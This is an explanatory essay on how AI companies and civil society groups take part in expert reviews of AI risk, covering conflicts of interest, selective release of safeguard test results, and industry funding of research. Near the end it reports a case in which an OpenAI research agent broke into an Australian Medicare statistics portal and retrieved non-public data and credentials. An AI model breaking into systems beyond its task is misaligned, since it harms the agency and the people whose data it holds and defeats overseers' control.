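# Companies and civil society in expert evidence reviews on AI risk

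## What an expert evidence review on AI risk is and who can take part

An evidence review is a commissioned report in which experts assess existing research for policymakers, without telling them which policy to adopt. The experts judge how reliable the findings are and describe where researchers agree, where they disagree and what nobody yet knows. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

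Governments began to commission large international reviews of AI risk in 2023. AI differs from climate in who holds the data. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that the companies that build AI systems own much of the most current data on what the systems can do and how people use them, and guard it for commercial reasons. These companies also stand to gain or lose from a review's conclusions. Anyone who convenes a review therefore has to decide early what part, if any, the companies should play.

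Three bodies come up repeatedly in this debate.

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations body of 40 experts. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 to report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

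The EU's scientific panel of independent experts has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed to support enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members must be independent of AI providers, though the panel is closer to a regulator's technical adviser than to a review body.

### From scope to publication

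A review begins by setting its scope, and it makes no findings on risks outside that scope. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out subjects the first edition had covered, such as bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Governments set the UN panel's broad scope when they adopted its founding resolution by consensus.

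Reviews differ in how they choose experts. The chair of the *International AI Safety Report* appoints the writers, with advice from the secretariat, under rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The UN held an open call for its panel, which drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them.

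The experts then search for evidence. Reviews in other fields have relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers, which other researchers vet before publication. AI researchers often publish important work before it is peer reviewed, so the UK government's rules accept sources without peer review as long as they are "high-quality". Unpublished material is harder to include. Pouget and colleagues note that the first *International AI Safety Report* process had no way to take in proprietary or classified data. This excluded most of the test results, usage data, incident records and details of safeguards that only an AI company has unless it releases them.

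During drafting, the experts turn studies into claims, and it can matter a lot whether a sentence includes "can", "often" or "in laboratory settings". Drafting can also be quick. The UN panel produced its preliminary report within three months of its first meeting, through one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online.

Outsiders then comment on the draft. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to subject specialists. They sent a consolidated draft to senior researchers, advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. (A civil society organisation is a non-profit body outside government and business, such as a rights group, consumer group, union or public-interest research group.) The writers decided which comments to use, taking them up "where appropriate".

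Reviews differ most in who approves the final text. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The chair of the *International AI Safety Report* decides on its final text, and a government's nominee who still disagrees can have the disagreement printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's nominee did so in the 2024 interim edition, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative". The UN panel works by broad consensus among its members, none of whom has to endorse every point, and UN officials do not approve the findings.

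Publication usually coincides with a diplomatic meeting. The UN panel had to be ready for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference of governments and other interested parties in Geneva in July 2026. A fixed date limits the time for every earlier stage, including how long the experts can wait for a company to answer a data request.

### Seven ways to take part

A company can take part in a review in at least seven ways, which give it very different amounts of power. People tend to argue about whether a review should "include industry", but that question has no good answer unless it specifies how industry would take part. "Industry" here means the firms that develop or sell AI systems, their employees, and the trade bodies that speak for them.

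Suppose a chapter of a review has to include a verdict on whether a safeguard works. The safeguard is a filter that a developer has added to its chatbot to block requests for help with making a biological weapon. The developer has tested the filter at length, and outside researchers have tested it a little.

| Role | What the person or organisation does | Power over the verdict on the filter |
|---|---|---|
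| Funder | Pays for the review, in money or in kind | None over the wording, unless the terms of the grant say otherwise; can refuse to pay for the next edition |
| Secretariat | Runs the process: meetings, timetable, collation of comments, editing | No vote, but handles the text and the comments on it every day |
| Panel member | Drafts the text or has a say in its conclusions | Chooses between "blocks", "usually blocks" and "blocks in the developer's own tests" |
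| Invited specialist | Informs the panel, having needed knowledge and a conflict of interest; neither drafts conclusions nor votes on them | Can explain how the filter works and where the tests are weak, then leaves the verdict to others |
| External reviewer | Comments on a draft; the panel may accept or reject the comment | Can object to "usually" and attach a study, but cannot make the panel change the word |
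| Observer | Attends meetings without drafting or voting | Can point out a paper that the panel has missed, if the rules let observers speak |
| Supplier of evidence | Hands over data, test results or documents | No say over the wording, but a large say over what the panel knows |

Panel members have the most formal power. Sitting on the panel is very different from sending in comments on a draft, but both count as "industry involvement" when a company's chief scientist does them.

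A developer can also influence the verdict without formal power, by choosing which data the panel sees. Suppose the developer ran ten rounds of tests, the filter did well in seven, and the developer releases only those seven. The verdict will be too favourable even if every member of the panel is scrupulous and has no ties to the company. Keeping the company off the panel does not prevent this. Any remedy would have to come from the terms on which the panel accepts the data.

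The secretariat's influence is easy to overlook because its work sounds clerical. Under the UK government's rules, it advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers, collates the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Someone in that position could weaken the verdict on the filter without voting, by the way they summarise forty pages of comments. The UN has tried to guard against this by having the people who help its panel with drafting answer to the panel on content and language. They answer to United Nations University, a separate UN body, only for administration.

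Funders and observers have the weakest formal claim to influence, so conveners have readily admitted them. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states encouraged the private sector, governments and foundations to fund the panel's work, provided that the contributions are public. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has long run reviews of ways to prevent cancer. Its *Guidelines for Observers* welcome people with relevant scientific credentials because they can help ensure that the experts consider all the published information. Observers must declare their interests, like all other participants.

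A convener can therefore accept a developer's test results, ask one of its engineers to explain them, and send the draft to its staff without putting any of its employees on the panel. A panel could also include the developer's chief scientist but have none of the developer's data, which would look much worse.

### Conflict of interest, bias and independence

Arguments about who should hold which role turn on three words that people often use as if they were interchangeable.

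A conflict of interest is a present financial, professional or personal stake that could impair a person's judgement in the review, whether or not it does. A panel member who owns shares in the filter's developer has a conflict of interest even if she judges fairly. Saying so is not an accusation, because it depends on her shareholding and not her character. Industry ties are shares, employment, consultancy, grants or other support that link an otherwise independent expert to industry. A stake can also be professional and involve no company, as when a professor has to weigh his own published study of the filter.

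Conveners differ slightly in which interests they ask candidates to disclose. The UN General Assembly asked for those that "may affect impartiality or independence". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also covers interests that others might reasonably perceive as compromising, including the circumstances of close family members.

Bias is a systematic lean in a judgement or in a body of evidence. A conflict of interest is one of many possible causes. A researcher with no stake in any company may have argued for ten years that filters of this kind always fail, and may read every new result in that light. The seven favourable test rounds in the example are a biased body of evidence, whoever reads them. A convener can therefore remove every conflict of interest and still be left with bias, while balancing a panel between optimists and pessimists does not deal with its members'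 conflicts. The policies in the US National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* treat a committee's make-up, its members' conflicts of interest and its independence from the project's sponsors as separate matters, which seems right.

A panel is independent of an outside party if it can reach and publish its conclusions without instruction, reward or veto from that party. Calling a panel independent is meaningful only if one names the party, and for AI reviews there are at least three possibilities.

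A review can be independent of companies without being independent of governments, and vice versa, though independence from companies gets most of the attention. Members of the UN panel promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* had full discretion over its content, although a government commissioned it and the UK government (2025) undertook to keep providing its secretariat until the report finds a long-term international home. Governments have their own interests in AI. Pouget and colleagues observe that many countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its dangers, and they name China and France among those that hope to build up their own AI industries. A panel with no industry ties could still need approval for its text from ministers who are seeking investment from AI companies.

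A review's donors may be companies or governments, which raises familiar concerns about influence, but they may also be foundations with firm views about how dangerous AI is. Publishing the donors' names lets readers judge for themselves, though the panel may still worry about who will fund next year's report.

### Accuracy, trust and use

A review has to be accurate, credible to the public, and used by policymakers. Even an accurate report will not affect policy if ministers ignore it, and a wrong one may do harm if they use it. Steps that help conveners achieve one of these aims often make another harder to achieve.

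Government approval makes a review's summary hard for officials to disown, because they have argued over each sentence. Pouget and colleagues credit the IPCC's procedure with carrying its findings into national and international policy. But a full cycle typically takes five to seven years, and approval may also make the review less candid. Critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions about climate impacts for political compromise. The delay would be a much bigger problem for AI, because a verdict on the filter that took five years to approve would describe a product no longer on sale. Bengio and colleagues reported that, in a single year, the programming tasks AI agents could complete reliably grew from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour.

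Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single review could meet all the demands on it, and proposed two. The UN would run a slow, broad review with governments deeply involved, and independent scientists would lead a fast, narrow one on advanced AI. They warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, which they thought might blur the message on risk and forgo the political backing that only the UN can supply. The UN partly adopted this model, since governments appointed the members of its panel but do not approve what they write, which made the process faster. After one preliminary report, it is still unclear whether governments will feel bound by findings they did not help draft.

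The choice of sources also involves a trade-off between accuracy and trust. If the panel uses only peer-reviewed research, anyone can check its reasoning about the filter, but it misses the newest and most detailed tests, which the developer holds. If it relies on the developer's private results, it may get closer to the truth but have no way to show this to a sceptical reader.

The choice of people also affects whether readers trust a review. The engineer who built a company's filter probably knows more about the filter's weak points than anyone else, and her help might well make a chapter more accurate, but few readers outside the company would believe it. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, acknowledges in its conflict-of-interest policy that allegations of such conflicts can undermine a report however competent the panel is. It also acknowledges that the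 most competent people in a field often hold the positions that lead to these allegations. The IAP decided that no rigid rules could settle such cases.

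## The argument for excluding companies

The case for keeping companies off a review panel does not depend on thinking badly of the people who work for them. It has four premises:

1. An AI company gains or loses money depending on what a review concludes about its products.
2. A stake of that kind tends to tilt what the company contributes, often without anyone lying or even noticing.
3. The other panel members, and later the readers, usually cannot detect the tilt, so they cannot correct for it.
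4. A company can pass on what it knows without having a say in the conclusions.

If all four are true, nobody who works for an AI company, or depends heavily on one for money, should be a panel member. Several civil society organisations in the Global Digital Justice Forum, a digital policy coalition, argued for this when the United Nations was designing its panel. According to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*, they wanted to keep industry-backed people off the panel but allow the panel to consult companies on clearly defined terms.

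That is milder than the rule in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which tells governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. Some sharp critics of technology companies also stop short of calling for a complete ban on contact. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) rejects "an absolute firewall" between industry and universities because collaboration can give academics data they could not get otherwise.

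The first premise is hard to dispute. Most of the research bears on the second and third, and much of it comes from industries other than AI.

### Choosing the questions

A company can affect what a review finds by funding research on some questions and not others. The tobacco industry's research body supported Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute, who studied asbestos. His work was sound, and asbestos does cause lung cancer, but the work also helped cigarette makers by giving people something else to blame for the disease. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner recount the case in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018). Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the more recent example of Coca-Cola, which has funded extensive research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise.

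Something similar may have happened in research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, sorted 295 papers from leading science journals into five topics. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in the topic on how misinformation spreads, where many experiments tested how people share false headlines. They were scarce in the topic on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, and that topic had only about half as many papers overall. The researchers could not tell whether companies had changed what academics studied or had backed academics who already wanted to study users. In either case, someone writing a review would have fewer papers to draw on about platforms than about how misinformation spreads.

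A company employee on the panel could do the same thing in its meetings. For the bioweapon filter, she might propose that the chapter ask whether the filter stops a curious teenager, which the developer has tested thoroughly, and leave out whether it stops a trained biologist with a month to work on it. Both questions are reasonable. Keeping her off the panel removes her influence on the choice, but the literature stays just as lopsided. The best the panel can do about that is to list the questions nobody has studied.

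### Releasing only the good results

Suppose the filter fails 10% of the time and the developer tests it in ten batches of 20 trials. We would expect about 20 failures across all 200 trials, but the batches will differ by luck. Typically, one batch has no failures, two or three have one, and the rest have two or more.

The developer releases the best three batches. Together they typically show about 2 failures in 60 trials, or 3.3%. Nobody has falsified a figure, and every batch followed the proper procedure. A panel that treats the 60 trials as a fair sample will think the filter fails a third as often as it does. A fair sample of that size would show so few failures only about one time in twenty.

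Small batches make this easier. If the developer had run two batches of 100 and released the better one, the typical figure would have been a little over 8%. If it had treated each trial as its own batch, it could have released 60 successes and no failures.

Weatherall and colleagues found the same pattern in a formal model of science and policy. Scientists in the model choose between two options, A, which works half the time, and B, which works slightly more often. They try the one they favour, share the results with colleagues, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policymakers initially favour A, run no tests, and learn only from what others send them. A "propagandist" wants them to keep preferring A.

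In one version, the propagandist runs honest experiments and publishes only those that favour A, as the developer did with its batches. In another, he runs no experiments and passes on only the independent scientists' results that favour A. For a wide range of settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist did best when studies were small and when A and B were hard to tell apart. Passing on other people's results often worked better than running experiments, and would cost less.

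In the model, policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. That is discouraging for AI, because there may be few outside scientists to consult about a particular company's filter. Policymakers learned the truth more slowly from a "fair" journalist, who reported one result for each option in every round, than from one who reported everything. A chapter that sets one company study against one independent study and calls the question open could have a similar effect.

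The policymakers in the model take every result at face value. A competent panel would not, and it can ask how many batches the developer ran. Excluding companies from the panel would remove members who argue that three batches are enough, but it would not stop developers from releasing results selectively. Drug Discovery News reports that some researchers who study drug trials prefer a different remedy, which is to let companies keep paying for trials but make them publish every result.

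Honest measurements can also produce a flattering figure because of when they are taken. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on studies of its platforms during the 2020 US election. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report in their 2025 article that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, and that the papers did not disclose these measures when published. They compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone is measuring the pollution.

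### Describing uncertainty

The wording of a finding depends partly on how strong the experts think evidence must be before it counts. A company has a reason to want them to require stronger evidence of harms than of benefits.

In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also give an example from Meta's research. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as large by chance if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted p-values below 0.1. The election studies, which looked for possible harms, used a stricter method that adjusts for the number of things tested. One of them found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before adjustment and 0.076 after, so the team reported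 no significant effect, although the result would have met the standard used for well-being.

The adjustment is good practice when researchers test many outcomes, and both standards may have been chosen without a conclusion in mind. But someone who read only the two verdicts would not know that they used different standards.

Excluding companies from the panel probably helps most here, because panel members choose the wording and would not have to accept a company's comments on the draft.

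### Funding congenial researchers

In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks follow an irregular heartbeat, so the drugs seemed likely to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious, and tested drugs by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful, and counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks instead of years.

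Drug companies funded researchers who were hopeful about the drugs. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding and published a great deal, and researchers like him went on to write textbooks and sit on official advisory panels. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

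*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses this history to argue that an industry can bias a field without corrupting anyone in it. Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies paid him. The companies looked for researchers whose methods suited them and gave those researchers the means to become influential.

They tested the idea in a simulation of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, with success rates of 50% and 45%. The researchers differ in their methods, and some methods make the worse treatment look better than it is. A company that sells the worse treatment gives extra resources to the researchers who use those methods. These researchers then run more trials, influence more colleagues and train more successors, who inherit their methods. The company's money made the field less likely to settle on the better treatment, even though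 the simulation was built so that receiving money never changed a researcher's judgement. The effect disappeared if everyone started with the same methods.

An independent public funder could make matters worse by backing the most productive researchers, because the company had made many of them productive. It improved the field's chances only when it ignored industry-funded work.

A convener who appoints the most-cited academics in a field could repeat that mistake, even if company employees are barred. Barring everyone a company has ever funded might prevent it, but the panel would lose some good people, since several industry-funded cardiologists played leading roles in the trial that exposed the problem with the drugs.

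Researchers without company money have interests too, such as defending their published views and winning grants. But academics' interests differ, so on a panel of 40 they should offset each other to some extent. Employees of AI companies have much the same stake in questions such as how strictly to regulate AI, so their interests mostly don't offset each other. The same problem arises among academics if a few funders support most of a field.

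### Pressure on employees

Contracts can also restrict what a company's employees say, whatever their own opinions. Scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 article. Suppose one of the developer's safety researchers sits on the panel and knows about the seven batches the developer kept back. She cannot mention them without breaking her contract, and she cannot honestly call the other three typical. She may therefore say nothing, and her silence will not alert her colleagues to the missing batches.

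Employees have accused technology companies of suppressing unwelcome research. The 2025 article describes three cases:

- Four Meta staff gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children from its apps and virtual-reality devices. They said that Meta had deleted and edited evidence, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the devices. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.
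- Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, had earlier leaked internal research on Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. Meta said that press reports had misrepresented the research.
- Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI at Google, lost her job after refusing to retract a paper on problems with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her. Google said that she had resigned.

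Only the Google case concerns the kind of AI models that the new reviews cover. The cases make it plausible that a company would pressure an employee who sat on a panel, but they are little evidence of how often companies suppress research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the leaks point to much more suppression. They may be right, but outsiders would see equally few leaks if companies had little to hide.

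### Losing trust without being biased

A company employee can make readers trust a review less, even if the employee is fair-minded and under no pressure. Governments seem to have had this in mind when they designed the UN panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments argued over how independent the panel should be of them, but widely agreed on the need to protect it from big technology companies. He now doubts that the protection will work, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big US technology firms. He bases this doubt on who employs them, and does not accuse any of the four of a mistake or a slanted judgement.

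Industry scientists find this kind of suspicion insulting. Holman and Bruner quote three who call it "peculiar and seemingly illogical" because scientists in companies, universities and government all trained at the same institutions, often in the same laboratories. That seems a fair defence of their character, but it does not help a reader in another country decide whether to believe the verdict on the filter.

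The argument from trust is easy to abuse, however. It needs no evidence that anyone is biased, so an opponent could use it to remove any expert by spreading enough suspicion. It is safer for a convener to announce in advance which types of tie are barred, such as current employment or shares, than to respond to complaints about individuals.

### Evidence from tobacco and medicine

One tobacco study is especially relevant because it examined review articles. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California found 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful, according to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*.

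The 88 is probably a ratio of odds, which is larger than the matching ratio of probabilities. If 10% of the independent reviews had found no harm, for instance, odds 88 times as high would mean that about 91% of the industry-linked reviews did, which is still nine times the share. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them, so most readers could not have taken the funding into account.

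The comparison does not show that money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies may have sought out authors who already doubted the danger, as the drug companies did with cardiologists. This hardly matters to a convener, because appointing such authors would tilt the review either way. Applying the result to AI panels is a bigger problem. Very few of the 106 reviews were systematic, meaning that they used a stated method to find and assess studies. One employee among 40 panel members, with outsiders commenting on the draft, has much less freedom than an author working alone.

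The evidence on drugs is more extensive and shows a smaller effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical-evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies were favourable, about 64% of the company-sponsored ones would be.

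The conclusions of company-sponsored studies were also more favourable overall. They agreed with the studies' own results 0.83 times as often as conclusions in other studies did, though this figure comes from only six papers. Nineteen papers addressed how much sponsorship inflates a drug's apparent benefit, but they reported their data too differently for the review to combine, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

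Part of the gap might not be due to bias, since companies may prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to work. But the standard checks for flaws in a study's methods did not explain the gap. Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that "we have no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". This is probably the best support for the third premise. If specialists in drug trials cannot find the bias in an individual study using formal checklists, an AI panel with three months to write a report is unlikely to do better.

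The tobacco comparison is unfair to AI companies in some ways. AI has large benefits that a company can describe truthfully, while cigarettes had few benefits to weigh against the risk of cancer. Tobacco companies also knew from their own research that smoking was dangerous, whereas nobody yet knows how large many AI risks are. Drug companies are a closer match because they sell useful products with side effects.

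AI companies have better opportunities to influence the evidence, though. Scientists could paint cigarette tar on mice without a tobacco company's permission, but outside researchers often need an AI company's permission to study its systems. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* describes industry's increasing control of computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Medicine has registries in which researchers must record a trial before they know the outcome, but journals that publish research on technology do not typically require this, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out in their 2025 article. If Weatherall and colleagues' model is right, uncertainty about the size of the risks also makes selective release easier, because a larger share of honest results will support the wrong conclusion.

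### How far industry ties reach in AI research

Studies of AI research have mostly counted industry ties without measuring how those ties affect conclusions. Their totals differ greatly because the studies count different things.

In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared big technology companies to tobacco companies, using data on research staff at several universities. According to Sirota's *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*, they reported that 58% of academics in AI ethics looked to big technology companies for money. When they also counted funding during graduate study and past jobs, the figure was 97% of those whose funding sources they could identify, or 65% of the whole group.

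Figures based on counts of papers are much lower. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at top AI conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies remained the main funders. The share of papers with at least one industry author falls in between. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers almost 59,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 28% had at least one author with an industry affiliation, but fewer than 3% had only industry authors.

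There are sources for both the claim that industry funds about a tenth of AI research and the claim that nearly all AI ethicists with known funding have received industry money. The figures on people are more useful for choosing a panel, because a convener appoints people, and a person's old grants and former jobs will not appear on their latest paper.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues traced such ties in social media research, where the worry about companies is similar. They checked 1,210 authors for recent funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A reader could identify an industry tie in 20% of the papers, but the researchers found one in 49%, including 42% of the papers whose authors had declared no competing interests. When they also counted editors' ties and estimated those of anonymous peer reviewers, the share rose to about 80%.

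Most authors had no tie. The ties were concentrated among the most prominent authors, and those with six or more of these papers almost always had one. A convener would think of these people first. Some of the ties are weak, however, since writing a paper with a company employee counts as one. Prominence may also attract company money rather than result from it. The researchers had links of their own to declare, since Microsoft has given money and computing credits to the university centre where two of them work.

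*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, looks at policy instead of academic research. It lists 27 ways in which companies can bend regulation to their interests, and the researchers found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape the public debate and what counts as knowledge were among the most common. The list may help a convener recognise a tactic, but the researchers say they did not set out to measure how much regulatory capture occurs.

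None of these studies examined an AI risk review or compared panels with and without company members, so they don't show how far one employee would shift the wording of a chapter. People who argue for exclusion have to rely on estimates from fields such as tobacco and medicine, where the effect ranges from modest to overwhelming.

### Companies that publicise risks

AI companies' positions are harder to predict than those of tobacco companies, which all wanted the same conclusion. Several leading AI developers publish evidence that their own systems could be dangerous, and some of their executives have asked for regulation. If a financial stake biases what a company says, one might expect all of them to play the risks down.

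Some critics suspect that companies gain from overstating certain risks. A warning that a system could help someone build a weapon also advertises the system's capabilities. Safety rules that a large company can easily afford may ruin a small competitor. Talk of future catastrophe may distract people from present complaints about privacy or copyright, much as research on asbestos helped cigarette makers by drawing attention away from smoking. This suspicion is based on motive, without evidence comparable to the 106 reviews of passive smoking. A company may also publish a warning because its staff believe it.

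A company could just as easily use selective release to make the filter look bad, perhaps because a competitor had made it. If it released the worst three of the ten batches, they would typically show about 10 failures in 60 trials, or 17%. The same 200 honestly run trials can therefore support a failure rate of 3.3% or 17%, when the true rate is 10%.

A company's bias is harder to correct when a panel does not know whether the company is overstating or understating risks. If companies always played risks down, the panel could treat their reassurances with extra caution. Not knowing the direction of the bias makes the tobacco comparison less useful, but it arguably strengthens the case for excluding companies.

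The direction of the bias may also vary with the company and the question. A company that keeps its model on its own servers might stress the dangers of models that anyone can download, while a company that offers such downloads would dispute them. On a panel, their employees might correct each other's bias on that question, but they would probably agree about whether developers should pay for the harm their systems cause.

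## The argument for including companies

Excluding company employees from a panel may make it easier to trust but less well informed. People who want companies involved usually argue that companies hold evidence nobody else has, that their staff have expertise that is scarce elsewhere, or that companies are more likely to act on findings they helped to shape. Even if all three claims are true, they don't show that companies should have seats on the panel, because companies can take part in other ways.

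### What only the companies know

Researchers at Stanford and other US universities publish an index of how much AI developers disclose about their main models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024.

The fall in scores overstates the change in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet, and two of the companies it scored for the first time, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14. But 41 is still low. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

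Companies disclosed more about testing, which matters most to a review of risks, though what they publish is often hard to check. The table lists the main kinds of evidence on what AI systems can do and how well developers control them. The reasons in the last column are partly guesswork, since companies don't always explain why they withhold information.

| Evidence | What companies publish | What they withhold | Likely reasons |
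|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests on released models | Headline results, often in a system card (a document that a developer issues with a new model) | Enough detail to repeat the tests; how many of the questions the model saw in training | Public test questions can end up in training data; rivals could copy the methods; some tests involve dangerous knowledge |
| Unreleased models | Little before release, unless something goes wrong | What the models can do, and which safeguards they run without | Competition; results that are still changing |
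| Use of AI in the firm's own research | Occasional figures that the firm calculates itself | The records behind the figures | Competition |
| Performance of safeguards | Success rates in the developer's own tests | How the safeguard works in detail, and what gets past it | Attackers could use the information |
| Misuse detected | Reports of child sexual abuse material; selected other cases | How common most other misuse is | Users' privacy; embarrassment |
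| Incidents | Some security incidents | An unknown number of others; wider harms to users | Unfixed vulnerabilities; unfinished investigations; legal liability |

Wan and colleagues found that companies test their main models extensively but often describe the methods too briefly for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests. If 20 questions in a 100-question test were also in the training data, a model that has memorised those 20 and can answer half of the rest will score 60%, when it would score only about 50% on questions it has not seen before. Outsiders cannot correct the score if they don't know about the overlap.

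Developers run experimental models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their products have. Outsiders may not know these models exist, so they may not know to ask about them. A review that covers only released models will therefore be somewhat behind what already exists.

AI companies will also be the first to notice if AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors. A company may publish the share of its research that its models do, but that share depends heavily on what the company counts. For example, a model may write most of the code for an experiment but have no part in choosing the experiment.

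Tests of safeguards also mean little without data on how people use the system. Suppose the bioweapon filter fails 10% of the time. About 100 dangerous requests get through each month if people send the chatbot 1,000, but only about one does if they send ten. The developer can at least estimate which volume is closer to the truth, but a panel with only the test result cannot.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society organisations, looked at what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. According to its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Privacy doesn't fully explain the gap. Partnership on AI thinks that companies that host their own models can track how and why people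 use them without compromising privacy. Companies that let people download their models may not have this data, because the models run on other people's computers.

At least some of the secrecy looks like a choice, since IBM scored 95 on the transparency index and disclosed six things that no other company did. Wan and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may insist on more documentation, and a company with more dangerous models might have better reasons for withholding information. The clearest example of information worth withholding is the details of safeguards, since publishing exactly how a safety filter works would help people get round it. That risk is a reason to leave the details out of a report, though companies may still be able to share them with the panel.

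### Who knew about the Medicare breach

Evidence about an incident can stay inside a company for months, and the company itself may not know it is there. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to research public spending on medicines. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

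- 18 June (19 June in Australia): the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's cybersecurity staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox.
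- 15 September: they confirm the vulnerability, and the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, learns of the incident.
- 19 September: the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out.

The Prime Minister told the public later that month. OpenAI's email came 84 days after the breach. The company took up to 55 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

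The reported facts changed again after the email. On 10 September OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But its 28 September statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

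The UN panel published its preliminary report in July, when OpenAI had apparently not yet found the breach, so an OpenAI employee on the panel could not have told the other members about it. By late August, the company knew and Australia did not. If a panel had been finishing a draft then, an OpenAI employee on it who had heard about the breach might have mentioned it, or a confidentiality agreement might have stopped her.

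Services Australia also had evidence. Its staff used its own logs to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Victims of an incident may hold records that a panel can compare with the company's account, but they can offer them only if they know the incident happened.

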